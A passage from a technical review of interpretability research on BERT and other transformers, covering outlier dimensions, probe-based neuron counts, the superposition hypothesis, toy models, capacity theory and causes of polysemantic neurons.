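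For BERT-base, this means the typical probability given to the correct word fell from about 10 percent to 1 percent. In XLNet, disabling two coordinates raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4. Size alone doesn't explain the damage, because disabling the 24 largest shifts in BERT-base, wherever they occurred, raised the loss only to 3.42.

Disabling the two coordinates also hurt fine-tuned models, lowering BERT's score for judging how similar two sentences are by 44 points. But when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them before fine-tuning, no task's score fell by more than 3 points. BERT can therefore learn the tasks without these coordinates, even though its trained weights rely on them. The number 308 isn't special, since another published copy of BERT-base has its outliers in different positions.

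Token frequency explains part of their role. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the size of coordinates 308 and 381 in BERT correlated with how often a token occurs in the training data, much more strongly than that of random coordinates. For 381, the correlation peaked in layers 4 to 6, where disabling it also did the most harm. For 308, the correlation was strongest in the first layers, but disabling it hurt word prediction most in the last ones. Without both coordinates, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often. Its attention heads also largely stopped concentrating on punctuation and the special tokens that mark the start and end of the input.

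The two outliers emerge during training, and similar ones occur outside language models. Puccetti and colleagues found that disabling two coordinates in a vision transformer cut its accuracy at sorting pictures into 100 classes from 92.5 to 84.9 percent. They found no outliers in a protein model or a speech model, and suggest this could be because those models have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that outlier dimensions in newer language models favour frequent tokens. This seems to be the opposite of their effect in BERT, so the link between outliers and token frequency is better established than the direction of that link.

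### How a few coordinates distort similarity

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two word vectors are, is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributed to the cosine similarity between tokens, using 500,000 random pairs. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one coordinate contributed at least 99 percent. In layer 11 of BERT, one contributed 88 percent, and with that coordinate removed, the similarities explained only 5 percent of the variation in the original ones. Random words had looked almost identical in some layers mainly because their vectors shared one or two very large coordinates.

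When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single coordinates in one of the last four layers, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the model's predictions. This is compatible with the damage that Kovaleva and colleagues saw, because they disabled outliers in all layers at once and found little effect when they disabled them only in the last layer. To correct the similarity measure, Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity.

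Outliers could affect some of the redundancy results more than others. Dalvi and colleagues' clustering uses correlation, which ignores scale, so outliers had no extra weight. Their CKA comparison of layers subtracts each coordinate's mean but doesn't rescale the coordinates. If the same coordinate had nearly all the variance in two layers, CKA would be close to the squared correlation between its values in those layers, regardless of the other 767 coordinates. The high similarity between neighbouring layers could therefore partly reflect a few outliers.

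Scale also affects neuron rankings. A coordinate with values ten times larger needs a weight only a tenth as large to have the same effect on a probe, so ranking by weight can place it too low unless the experimenter standardises the activations first. Probeless can place such a coordinate too high, because it ranks coordinates by raw differences between averages.

### Counting again on rotated axes

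Outliers show that BERT's axes matter for two or three coordinates. The focused linguistic properties involve dozens or hundreds of coordinates, and sets that small can arise even on arbitrary axes.

Suppose that a single direction distinguishes nouns from other words. Nouns lie at +a along it and other words at −a, both are equally common, and every direction has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the direction coincides with an axis, one coordinate is enough. After a random rotation, any chosen set of coordinates holds a share q of the direction's squared length, and the best probe on that set is correct with probability

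Φ(a√q)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the best two of 768 coordinates, q is about 0.027, and for the best 35 it is about 0.26. With a strong signal of a = 10, two coordinates then give about 95 percent accuracy and 35 give almost 100. With a = 3, they give about 69 and 94 percent. So the two coordinates that separate English tenses in multilingual BERT, or the 35 at which returns diminish, may reflect a strong signal rather than special axes.

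Repeating the count after a random rotation would distinguish the two explanations. The test would be to multiply the recorded activations by a random rotation matrix, search again for a minimal set with the same labels and margin, and average over several rotations. A count over all layers should use the same matrix for every layer, so that coordinates stay aligned across depth. If part of speech still needed about 400 coordinates, BERT's axes would not explain the result. If it needed thousands, the original coordinates would be informative units. Standardising the coordinates before rotating would be sensible, because otherwise the rotation spreads the outliers' variation over every coordinate and makes small sets look worse than they should.

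Hernandez and Andreas (2021) ran nearly this check in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*. When their probe could use any directions in a layer of BERT, it needed only 4 to 10 of them to come within five points of its best accuracy on part of speech. When they restricted it to coordinates, it needed more than half of the 768. This suggests that part of speech occupies a small subspace not aligned with the axes. But they removed coordinates one at a time without retraining the probe, which exaggerates how many it needs, and they describe their figure as an upper bound.

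Hernandez and Andreas also found that the model uses such directions. When they removed a subspace of three or four dimensions from BERT's last layer, the model became worse at matching a verb to its subject but still predicted where a noun or a verb belonged.

Researchers still commonly select single coordinates. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained probes on 9,216 output coordinates to recognise text written by each of six language models. For each language model, between 45 and 62 coordinates were selected repeatedly across training samples, and probes on these alone reached 86.5 to 97.2 percent accuracy. They acknowledge that the residual stream lacks the natural axes of MLP neurons. They cite the work on outliers as evidence that single coordinates carry meaningful signals, but that work concerns only a handful of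 coordinates. Repeated selection also does not establish that single coordinates are meaningful, because any fixed set of axes, including randomly rotated ones, could yield a stable selection from the same model.

Neither Durrani and colleagues nor Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compare their counts with counts on rotated axes. The Anthropic team rotated activations to measure kurtosis, not to count the coordinates a probe needs. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for BERT's linguistic properties, although it requires only recorded activations, without further training of BERT.

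## What is superposition?

Like MLP neurons, the neurons in image-recognition networks each have their own nonlinearity, and some seem to have one clear function. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves, each in a different orientation. But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to strongly activate it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

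A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to trace. If two connected neurons each respond to five things, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treated each MLP neuron in a language model as a memory, with its incoming weights as the key and its outgoing weights as the value. The keys correlated with patterns in the training text that people could recognise, mostly shallow ones in the lower layers and ones more about meaning in the upper layers. The values favoured words likely to follow those patterns. But recognisable patterns are weak evidence about how a network is organised. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), whose work Shi and colleagues review,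 found coherent patterns for random directions in activation space about as often as for neurons.

Olah and colleagues suggested that polysemantic neurons arise because a network spreads each feature over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons. They called this superposition.

### Sums of overlapping directions

The hypothesis starts from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction. A layer's activation vector is then

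h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is the feature's strength on the current input. Most strengths are zero on any given input. The layer has m dimensions, and n is larger than m.

To read feature i from this vector, the next layer can take the dot product of h with wᵢ. If wᵢ has length 1, the result is

fᵢ + Σⱼ fⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference. It vanishes if all the directions are at right angles, but m dimensions have room for only m such directions. With more features than that, some must overlap.

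Interference does little harm if the overlapping features are rarely active together, and many features of language are very rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including the researchers themselves, and that each of these people's names probably makes up less than a millionth of the text. A neuron reserved for one such person would be idle almost all the time. The researchers suggest that a trained network works like a noisy copy of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

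### Training a network with known features

In a real network, nobody knows the full list of features. *Toy Models of Superposition* avoids this problem by using artificial data whose features the researchers chose. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

The network has to squeeze x through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it:

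h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W turns the n features into m numbers, and its columns are the feature directions. Its transpose Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each direction. The network then adds a learned constant b for each feature, and the ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

in which Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. A mistake on an important feature therefore costs more.

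Elhage and colleagues first trained a version without the ReLU. It always stored only the m most important features, in directions at right angles to each other, however sparse the inputs were. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As the inputs became sparser, it began to store more features than it had dimensions, starting with the less important ones.

The table shows the results that Elhage and colleagues give for five features in two dimensions. The middle column follows from the sparsity.

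| Chance that a feature is zero | Inputs with two or more active features | What the network stores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | the two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | 26% | the four most important, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 90% | 8% | all five, as a pentagon |

Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, but storing an extra one causes interference. Without the ReLU, even a single active feature produces errors on all the features that overlap with it, and storing extra features never reduces the total error. The ReLU removes these errors when they are negative, so most of the remaining error comes from inputs with several active features, which become rare as sparsity rises.

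### Three features in a plane

For example, three directions of length 1 can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. With b set to zero, the network computes the following.

| Input x | WᵀWx | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

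With one active feature, the interference is entirely negative and the ReLU removes it, so the reconstruction is perfect. With two equally strong features, each weakens the other by half. If one is less than half as strong as the other, it disappears from the output. With three equally strong features, the directions cancel and the network outputs zeros, as it would for an empty input.

The failures with two and with three active features have different causes. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) then has the same vector as a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no decoder could tell them apart. But if at most two of the colours are ever active, each vector corresponds to only one combination of strengths, which a better decoder than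 this one could recover.

Whether the third feature is worth storing depends on how often the features are active. Suppose all three are equally important, and each is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The squared error is 0.5 when two are active and 3 when all three are, which averages

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the third's average, which gives a loss of p(1 − p). The two losses are equal at p = 1/3. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0165 from sharing and 0.09 from dropping the third feature. At p = 0.5, sharing gives more than twice the loss of dropping. A trained network can also adjust b and the lengths of the directions, so its threshold may differ.

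The choice of decoder matters even for two features in a single dimension. Shi and colleagues consider features that point in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, where each is again 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. With p = 0.1, a ReLU decoder accounts for 89 percent of each feature's variance. The best linear estimate accounts for at most 50 percent, however rare the features are. This limit does not apply to the logistic-regression probes used on BERT, because they convert the weighted sum into a probability. A probe for the first feature only has to separate h = 1 from h = 0 and h = −1.

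### Room in high dimensions

A plane is a bad place for superposition, because any three directions in it must include two with a dot product of at least 0.5 in size. In general, if n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

This gives 0.5 for three directions in a plane, but only 0.036 for 76,800 directions in 768 dimensions. BERT-base has 768 coordinates in a layer, so 76,800 directions would mean a hundred features per coordinate.

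The network can come fairly close to this with random directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.036 in absolute value, and among 76,800 random directions the worst pair overlaps by only about 0.22. If we allow a small fixed overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A network with many feature directions may still be unable to use them all at once, because the small overlaps between them add up. With random directions in 768 dimensions and 20 active features of strength 1, the interference on an inactive feature is typically about 0.16. With 300 active features it is about 0.62, which is hard to distinguish from a real signal. A slightly negative bias b can remove small errors, but it also weakens every true signal a little.

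Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how many active features the toy model's decoder can handle. They simplified the task by making every feature either 0 or 1 and requiring only that the output be nonzero for exactly the active features. For random inputs, well-spread directions allow up to about m/log n active features with high probability. If the decoder must succeed on every possible combination, even the best-spread directions allow only about √m. Both limits omit constant factors. For m = 768, √m is about 28. In the proofs, b is roughly the same small negative number for all features, similar to the values toy models learn in training.

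There is also a limit on the total number of features. Elhage and colleagues derive it from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each feature is active with probability p, the number of features that m dimensions can support is at most proportional to

m / (p log(1/p))

Again leaving out a constant, this allows about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and about 145 at p = 0.001. So for a fixed sparsity, doubling the width of a layer only doubles the limit on the number of features, even though the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with width.

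### Which features get a dimension of their own?

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured how much of a dimension each feature receives. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum now includes i itself. Capacity is 1 if no other direction overlaps with wᵢ and 0 if the network ignores the feature. In the 120-degree example it is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 for each feature. Two features pointing in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and the five in a regular pentagon have 2/5 each. The capacities of all features together can never exceed the number of dimensions.

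A network that minimises its loss should allocate this capacity where it reduces the loss most. If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for one feature than for another that shares dimensions with it, moving capacity from the second to the first lowers the loss. At the optimum, a little more capacity would therefore reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension to itself if more capacity would reduce the loss by more than this amount even then. It gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less.

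Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network with squaring neurons, whose task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ². Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ is its importance. The result depends on the kurtosis k of the features, the same measure of extreme values that the Anthropic team applied to activations, here taken over many inputs for one feature:

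Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (k − 3)

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The threshold λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. This formula holds for k above 3. At 3 or below, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

Sparse features have high kurtosis. A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then takes one of two opposite values at random, has a kurtosis of 1/p. At p = 0.1, features with an importance above λ each get their own dimension, those between 0.22λ and λ share dimensions, and those below 0.22λ are not represented. A feature with importance 0.5λ gets about 36 percent of a dimension. At p = 0.01, features with an importance as low as 0.02λ share dimensions.

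This explains why superposition in the toy models starts with the less important features. The theory is less informative about how the directions are arranged. Elhage and colleagues found neat shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, but suspected these were partly a peculiarity of their model. The squaring network instead puts all its shared features into one large, less orderly group. In the toy models, features that often occur together tend to get directions at right angles, while features that rarely do tend to point in opposite directions.

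### From directions to neurons

Rotating the narrow layer of the basic toy model changes none of its outputs, as with the residual stream, so this model can't tell us whether a single neuron will be polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second model with a ReLU on the narrow layer itself:

h = ReLU(Wx)

This model had five neurons and ten features. When the features were dense, each neuron represented a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and at intermediate sparsity the model had both single-feature and polysemantic neurons.

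A third model had to compute the absolute value of each feature, which takes two neurons per feature if none are shared, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Without sharing, its 40 neurons could handle only 20 of the 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained network handled more features than it had neurons by using each of several neurons for more than one feature. Many of these neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for others. The inputs that activate such a neuron most would nearly all contain its primary feature, while weaker activations would have mixed causes. A researcher who looked only at the top examples could easily mistake it for a monosemantic neuron.

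Training does not always find such solutions. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about a 2025 network whose 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the others, which its creators took as evidence of computation in superposition. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the target output. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the clean task. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute ten to twelve features. So sparse features and a shortage of neurons do not guarantee that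 a network computes in superposition, because the loss also matters.

### One kind of distributed code

Superposition requires feature directions that overlap, so a code can be distributed without being in superposition. For example, a rotated layer can have polysemantic neurons even though its feature directions are at right angles. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that also requires a decoder to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Without that requirement, any set of overlapping directions would count, even if the network had lost the information.

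Elhage and colleagues liken superposition to only one of the two "distributed" codes for Thorpe's coloured shapes, the dense code, which uses four neurons for sixteen items. That code works only if the network never needs to represent two items at once. Superposition in the toy models is less extreme, since it still works when a few features are active at the same time.

The idea of superposition is older than circuits research. The earliest reference to it in artificial neural networks that Elhage and colleagues know of is work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues on fixed word vectors, such as those fastText produces. A word with several senses has only one such vector. Arora and colleagues proved, under a simplified model of how text is produced, that this vector is approximately a sum of vectors for the separate senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs. They recovered the sense vectors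 with sparse coding, which looks for a set of directions so that each word's vector is a sum of only a few of them. The vector for "tie", for example, contains one part close to words about clothing and another close to words about competition results.

This is an early case of overlapping meanings in a real language representation. It differs from the hypothesis about transformers because a fixed word vector always contains all its senses, while a transformer's active features change with the context, and its later layers have to use those features despite the interference.

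### How well established is it in 2026?

Superposition certainly occurs in toy models. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, replicated the basic results of Elhage and colleagues soon after they appeared. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also proved that the toy model's decoder can identify the active features when there are many more features than dimensions.

Reviewers disagree more about superposition in trained language models. Ivanitskiy and colleagues see ample evidence for it, citing word vectors and the features researchers have extracted from models such as Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls it "a hypothesis, not an established fact" for large language models. One reason is that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, even in networks with enough neurons for all their features. Another is that methods for extracting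 features can return interpretable ones whether or not the network uses superposition.

The more cautious view is better supported, because the largest feature counts come from methods that assume much of the hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues explicitly based their search for features in Claude 3 Sonnet on it. In their dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is the kind of sparsity that superposition needs. But they chose the size of each dictionary in advance and penalised it during training for having many active features. The result fits the hypothesis but can't establish how many features the model itself has.

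The final step of a language model is a more direct example. BERT-base has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and scores each one by comparing its vector with a 768-number output. If each token counts as a feature, there are about 40 times as many features as dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to explain why wider models make better predictions. In Liu and colleagues' toy model with strong superposition, loss falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width. In open language models, they found that loss falls roughly as 1/m^0.91. The match is good, but it depends on treating tokens as the features and was measured only at the last step, so it doesn't show what happens in earlier layers.

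The assumption that each feature has one direction is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some quantities follow curves through activation space and some concepts take up several dimensions. These findings don't rule out superposition, but they make it harder to say what a count of features should include. To demonstrate superposition convincingly for the features that do have a single direction, a study would have to recover more of them from one layer than the layer has dimensions and measure how accurately a decoder can read each one. A list of polysemantic neurons can't establish the number of features or the accuracy of decoding.

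## Which findings from BERT does superposition explain?

Probing studies of BERT produced four findings that superposition might explain. Small and even random sets of output coordinates can predict many labels. Most coordinates look redundant, although dimensions should in theory be scarce. Predicting function words takes fewer coordinates than predicting nouns, and a single coordinate often helps predict several labels. Superposition predicts something like each of these findings, but so do other explanations, and none of the studies tried to distinguish between them. The link to superposition is therefore an inference, and the experiments that would settle each case have only been proposed.

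### Why small and random sets are enough

Features in superposition usually have directions spread across many coordinates, so almost any large sample of coordinates is enough for a probe to detect them. But a feature can also be spread across many coordinates without sharing its dimensions with any other feature.

Suppose that nouns and other words are equally common and that their average vectors differ slightly on all 768 coordinates of a layer. The gap on each coordinate is 0.29 standard deviations, and the remaining variation is independent noise. The evidence from k coordinates then adds up to a separation of

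d = 8√(k/768)

standard deviations, and the best probe on those coordinates is correct with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Coordinates, chosen at random | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 55.7% |
| 77 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 192 | 4 | 97.7% |
| 384 | 5.7 | 99.8% |
| 768 | 8 | 99.997% |

A probe that uses one coordinate does barely better than chance, yet one that uses a random quarter of the layer scores only 2.3 points lower than one that uses all of it. Any two coordinates correlate at only about 0.02, because the difference between nouns and other words adds about 0.02 to each coordinate's noise variance of 1. Dalvi and colleagues clustered coordinates by the distance 1 − |r|, which would be about 0.98 for every pair here. Even their loosest threshold, 0.9, would leave all 768 coordinates in separate clusters. Their method would therefore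 find no redundancy in this layer, even though a probe can do nearly as well without three quarters of it.

This could be why Takeshita and colleagues found that correlations between the coordinates of text vectors did not explain how well the vectors work after a random half of the coordinates is removed. The example contains one feature in 768 dimensions, so the effect doesn't require superposition.

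Training may favour spreading a feature over several neurons because the spreading itself is useful. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) cites Marshall and Kirchner's argument that codes with polysemantic neurons are efficient and also redundant, which protects them against noise. One source of noise is dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen numbers to zero so that the network can't rely on any one of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) discusses noise during training as an alternative explanation to superposition, because it could spread a single feature over several neurons.

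BERT was trained with 10 percent dropout. If a feature were stored on one coordinate, dropout would erase it one time in ten. If it were spread evenly over all 768, losing a random tenth would only reduce the separation from 8 to 7.6. Dropout therefore favors spreading features out, but less strongly than these figures suggest, because in BERT it removes numbers only from what a block adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest of the stream alone. Training BERT with and without dropout and comparing the two models' accuracy on random subsets of coordinates would show how much this matters.

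Isolating superposition would require checking for interference, meaning whether a probe on the full layer makes more errors on a feature when other features are active. Measuring the accuracy of random subsets of neurons on one label at a time can't show this.

### Spare neurons and scarce dimensions

The noise in the example could itself consist of other features. Suppose 1,200 yes-or-no features share the 768 dimensions in random directions, and each is active on 1 percent of words. About 12 are then active on any given word. Each typically shifts the reading of any other feature by 0.29, and 12 independent shifts of that size combine to √12 × 0.29, or about 1. This matches the noise assumed before, so the accuracies in the table apply to each of the 1,200 features, at least when half the words in the test have the feature.

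This layer has more features than dimensions, yet a probe for any one feature still reaches 90 percent accuracy with a tenth of the coordinates. The model would do much worse with that tenth because it has to detect all the features at once. If it used the probe's threshold, it would wrongly detect about 120 of the 1,188 inactive features on every word, while only 12 features are active. A stricter threshold could reduce the false alarms to about one per word, but it would miss seven in ten of the active features. With all 768 coordinates, the model would make about one false alarm in 26 words.

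BERT can be short of dimensions even though most of its coordinates are redundant for a probe. Dalvi and colleagues tested eleven tasks, each with its own probe, but BERT has to be ready to predict any of about 30,000 tokens. The right prediction may depend on the topic, the style, an earlier name or a fact about the world. A coordinate that adds nothing to a part-of-speech probe may still help BERT make such predictions.

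A probe also tests only whether a layer stores a feature. The model has to compute new features from the stored ones, which can take far more neurons. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute many yes-or-no outputs of the form "A and B are both active". If only a few features are active at a time, storing n such outputs takes a width proportional to log n. But a network design that can be set to compute any ordered list of n such outputs needs a width of at least about √(n log n), for a fixed number of layers and fixed precision. Ignoring constants, a million outputs take a width of about 14 to store and at least about 3,700 to compute. The proof covers families of tasks, so a network for a single task may need less. Still, it shows why a layer could have many more neurons than a probe needs but few to spare for the model's own computation.

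These findings are compatible with superposition, but they don't show that BERT's dimensions are scarce, because BERT may simply be larger than it needs to be. One could test this by restricting each layer's activations to fewer dimensions, retraining the surrounding weights, and measuring how well BERT predicts masked words. If dimensions are scarce, the loss should rise as soon as the layers become narrower. They would not be scarce if 115 dimensions per layer, or 15 percent, were enough. The capacity theory of Scherlis and colleagues suggests that the least important features would disappear first, so rare words and facts would be a more sensitive test than parts of speech.

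### Function words and nouns

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. In Scherlis and colleagues' model, sufficiently important features each get a whole dimension. This would explain the contrast in BERT. Words like "to" and "the" get their own dimensions because they appear in almost every sentence and matter for predicting neighbouring words, while most kinds of noun are rare and share dimensions.

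Superposition explains the details less well. Durrani and colleagues found interjections among the most focused labels, even though interjections are rare in newspaper text. Nouns, as a single category, are extremely common, so a "noun" feature should be a good candidate for its own dimension. Even then, that dimension might not line up with a coordinate, so a probe restricted to coordinates might still need many of them.

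A better explanation may be that "noun" combines many finer features. BERT could represent companies, animals, months, emotions and so on separately, and a probe for nouns would have to detect them all. The tag for "to" covers a single word, so its probe only has to recognise that word. Months support this explanation because they are nouns, yet they took very few neurons in both recurrent models and transformers. The number of neurons would then depend more on how varied a label's members are than on whether the class is open or closed. Superposition could still play a part if there are more kinds of noun than dimensions, but nouns would need more neurons than "to" even if every kind had its own dimension.

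The probe could also create some of the contrast. Its loss sums errors over all the training words, so a label with few examples has little influence on the total, but the λ₁ penalty applies equally to every label's weights. A rare label can therefore end up with few nonzero weights even if BERT spreads the information widely. This would fit interjections but not "to".

Probes on matched groups of words could separate these explanations. One such probe could compare the determiners with an equal number of nouns with similar meanings, using as many examples of each determiner as of its matching noun. The probe's training data would then contain both groups equally often, but the determiners would still have been far more frequent in BERT's own training data. If the determiners still took fewer coordinates, BERT would probably be encoding frequent words more compactly. If the difference disappeared,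 the number of examples or the variety within the labels would be enough to explain it. Probes for single kinds of noun would test the union account, which predicts that most kinds are focused, each on different coordinates.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Durrani and colleagues also found that the coordinates selected in BERT tend to serve several labels, whereas XLNet's are more exclusive. BERT's coordinates may not be polysemantic, however, and even if they are, superposition may not be the cause.

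*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) shows how easily overlap can be mistaken for polysemanticity. It defines the salient neurons for a concept as the 30 percent with the highest activations, and treats a neuron as polysemantic if it is salient for more than one concept. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 next-word prediction model, more than 60 percent of the salient neurons for positive and negative film reviews overlapped, compared with the 30 percent expected by chance. But both kinds of review discuss actors, plots and directors, so a neuron that responded only to words about film would be salient for both without having two meanings.

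*Understanding AI from the Inside* sets a higher standard, counting a neuron as polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour for both. Durrani and colleagues did not intervene in the model, so their shared coordinates have not met this standard.

Even a truly polysemantic neuron isn't necessarily a sign of superposition. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, describes three other ways one can arise. The features may lie along orthogonal directions that don't line up with the neurons, as after a rotation. The network may represent features nonlinearly. Or it may use a compositional code without separate features.

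The second possibility can be mistaken for a mix of unrelated meanings. If the months are numbered from 0 for January to 11 for December, a neuron could compute cos(2π · 5k/12) for month k. It would be most active for January, June and August, which have little in common. But its activation depends on a single quantity, the month's position on a circle, and goes through five cycles over the year. Chan points to networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, which compute their answers using waves of this kind.

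A code without separate features could resemble the dense four-neuron code for Thorpe's coloured shapes. Each neuron would then respond to about half of the items, regardless of their meaning. Elhage and colleagues liken superposition to that code, so whether this case counts as superposition depends partly on the definition. Chan had no concrete example from a real model of polysemanticity without superposition, and thought that superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

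Chance is another possible cause. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) trained small networks with at least one neuron for every feature. Like the toy models of superposition, these networks had to reconstruct their input from a hidden layer. A penalty on hidden activations pushed each feature towards a single neuron. Each feature's weights start out random, and the strongest one tends to grow while the others shrink to zero, so the feature usually ends up on the neuron that happened to respond to it most at the start.

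Two features have the same initial favourite among m neurons with probability 1/m. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and therefore about n²/2m collisions. In half of them, the two features pull the neuron in the same direction. They interfere with each other, and training drives one of them out. In the other half they pull in opposite directions, so the ReLU at the output removes the interference and both can stay. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

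n² / 4m

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula. It gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the smallest network and 4 for the largest, even though the largest has 16 neurons per feature.

The training data never contained two active features at once, so features could share a neuron without interfering with each other. Lecomte and colleagues consider this fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together, but they did not test how the result changes when features coincide. Their later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty on activations. BERT's training has no such penalty, but its dropout does add noise.

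If features share neurons only by chance, sharing should become rarer in proportion to the network's width, and it should disappear if training starts from weights in which no two features favour the same neuron. If they share because there are too few neurons, sharing would return even after such a start. Nobody knows a large language model's features well enough to choose such weights. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured the relative contributions of rotation, training noise and scarce capacity in a trained model.

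### Same word or same meaning?

A neuron may also respond to two meanings because the same word expresses both. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between neurons has this cause. If a neuron is active for "bank" in a sentence about money and in one about a river, standard measures count it as evidence of two concepts packed together, even though the neuron may only be responding to the word.

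They chose 407 nouns and verbs, each with at least two clearly different senses, from texts in which people had marked the sense of each word. They then paired sentences in a two-by-two design.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) in both sentences | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

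For each pair, they recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the two words and computed their cosine similarity. They did this in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, including BERT-base, GPT-2, and models from the Pythia and LLaMA-2 families. In every model, the same word with different meanings produced more overlap on average than different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for different words. The order was the same with two other measures of overlap, and when they repeated the experiment in three models on sentences from Wikipedia.

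To compare layers and models, Ait Hou and Hwa used the ratio

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both same − neither same)

R is positive if the word matters more than the meaning. If sharing a word adds w to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds m, whatever else the sentences share, then R equals (w − m)/(w + m). The share of overlap that comes from the word is w/(w + m), which equals (1 + R)/2, not R. The last two columns below use this conversion.

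| Model | R, first layer | R, last layer | Word's share, first layer | Word's share, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.66 | 0.21 | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 87% | 65% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 96% | 64% |
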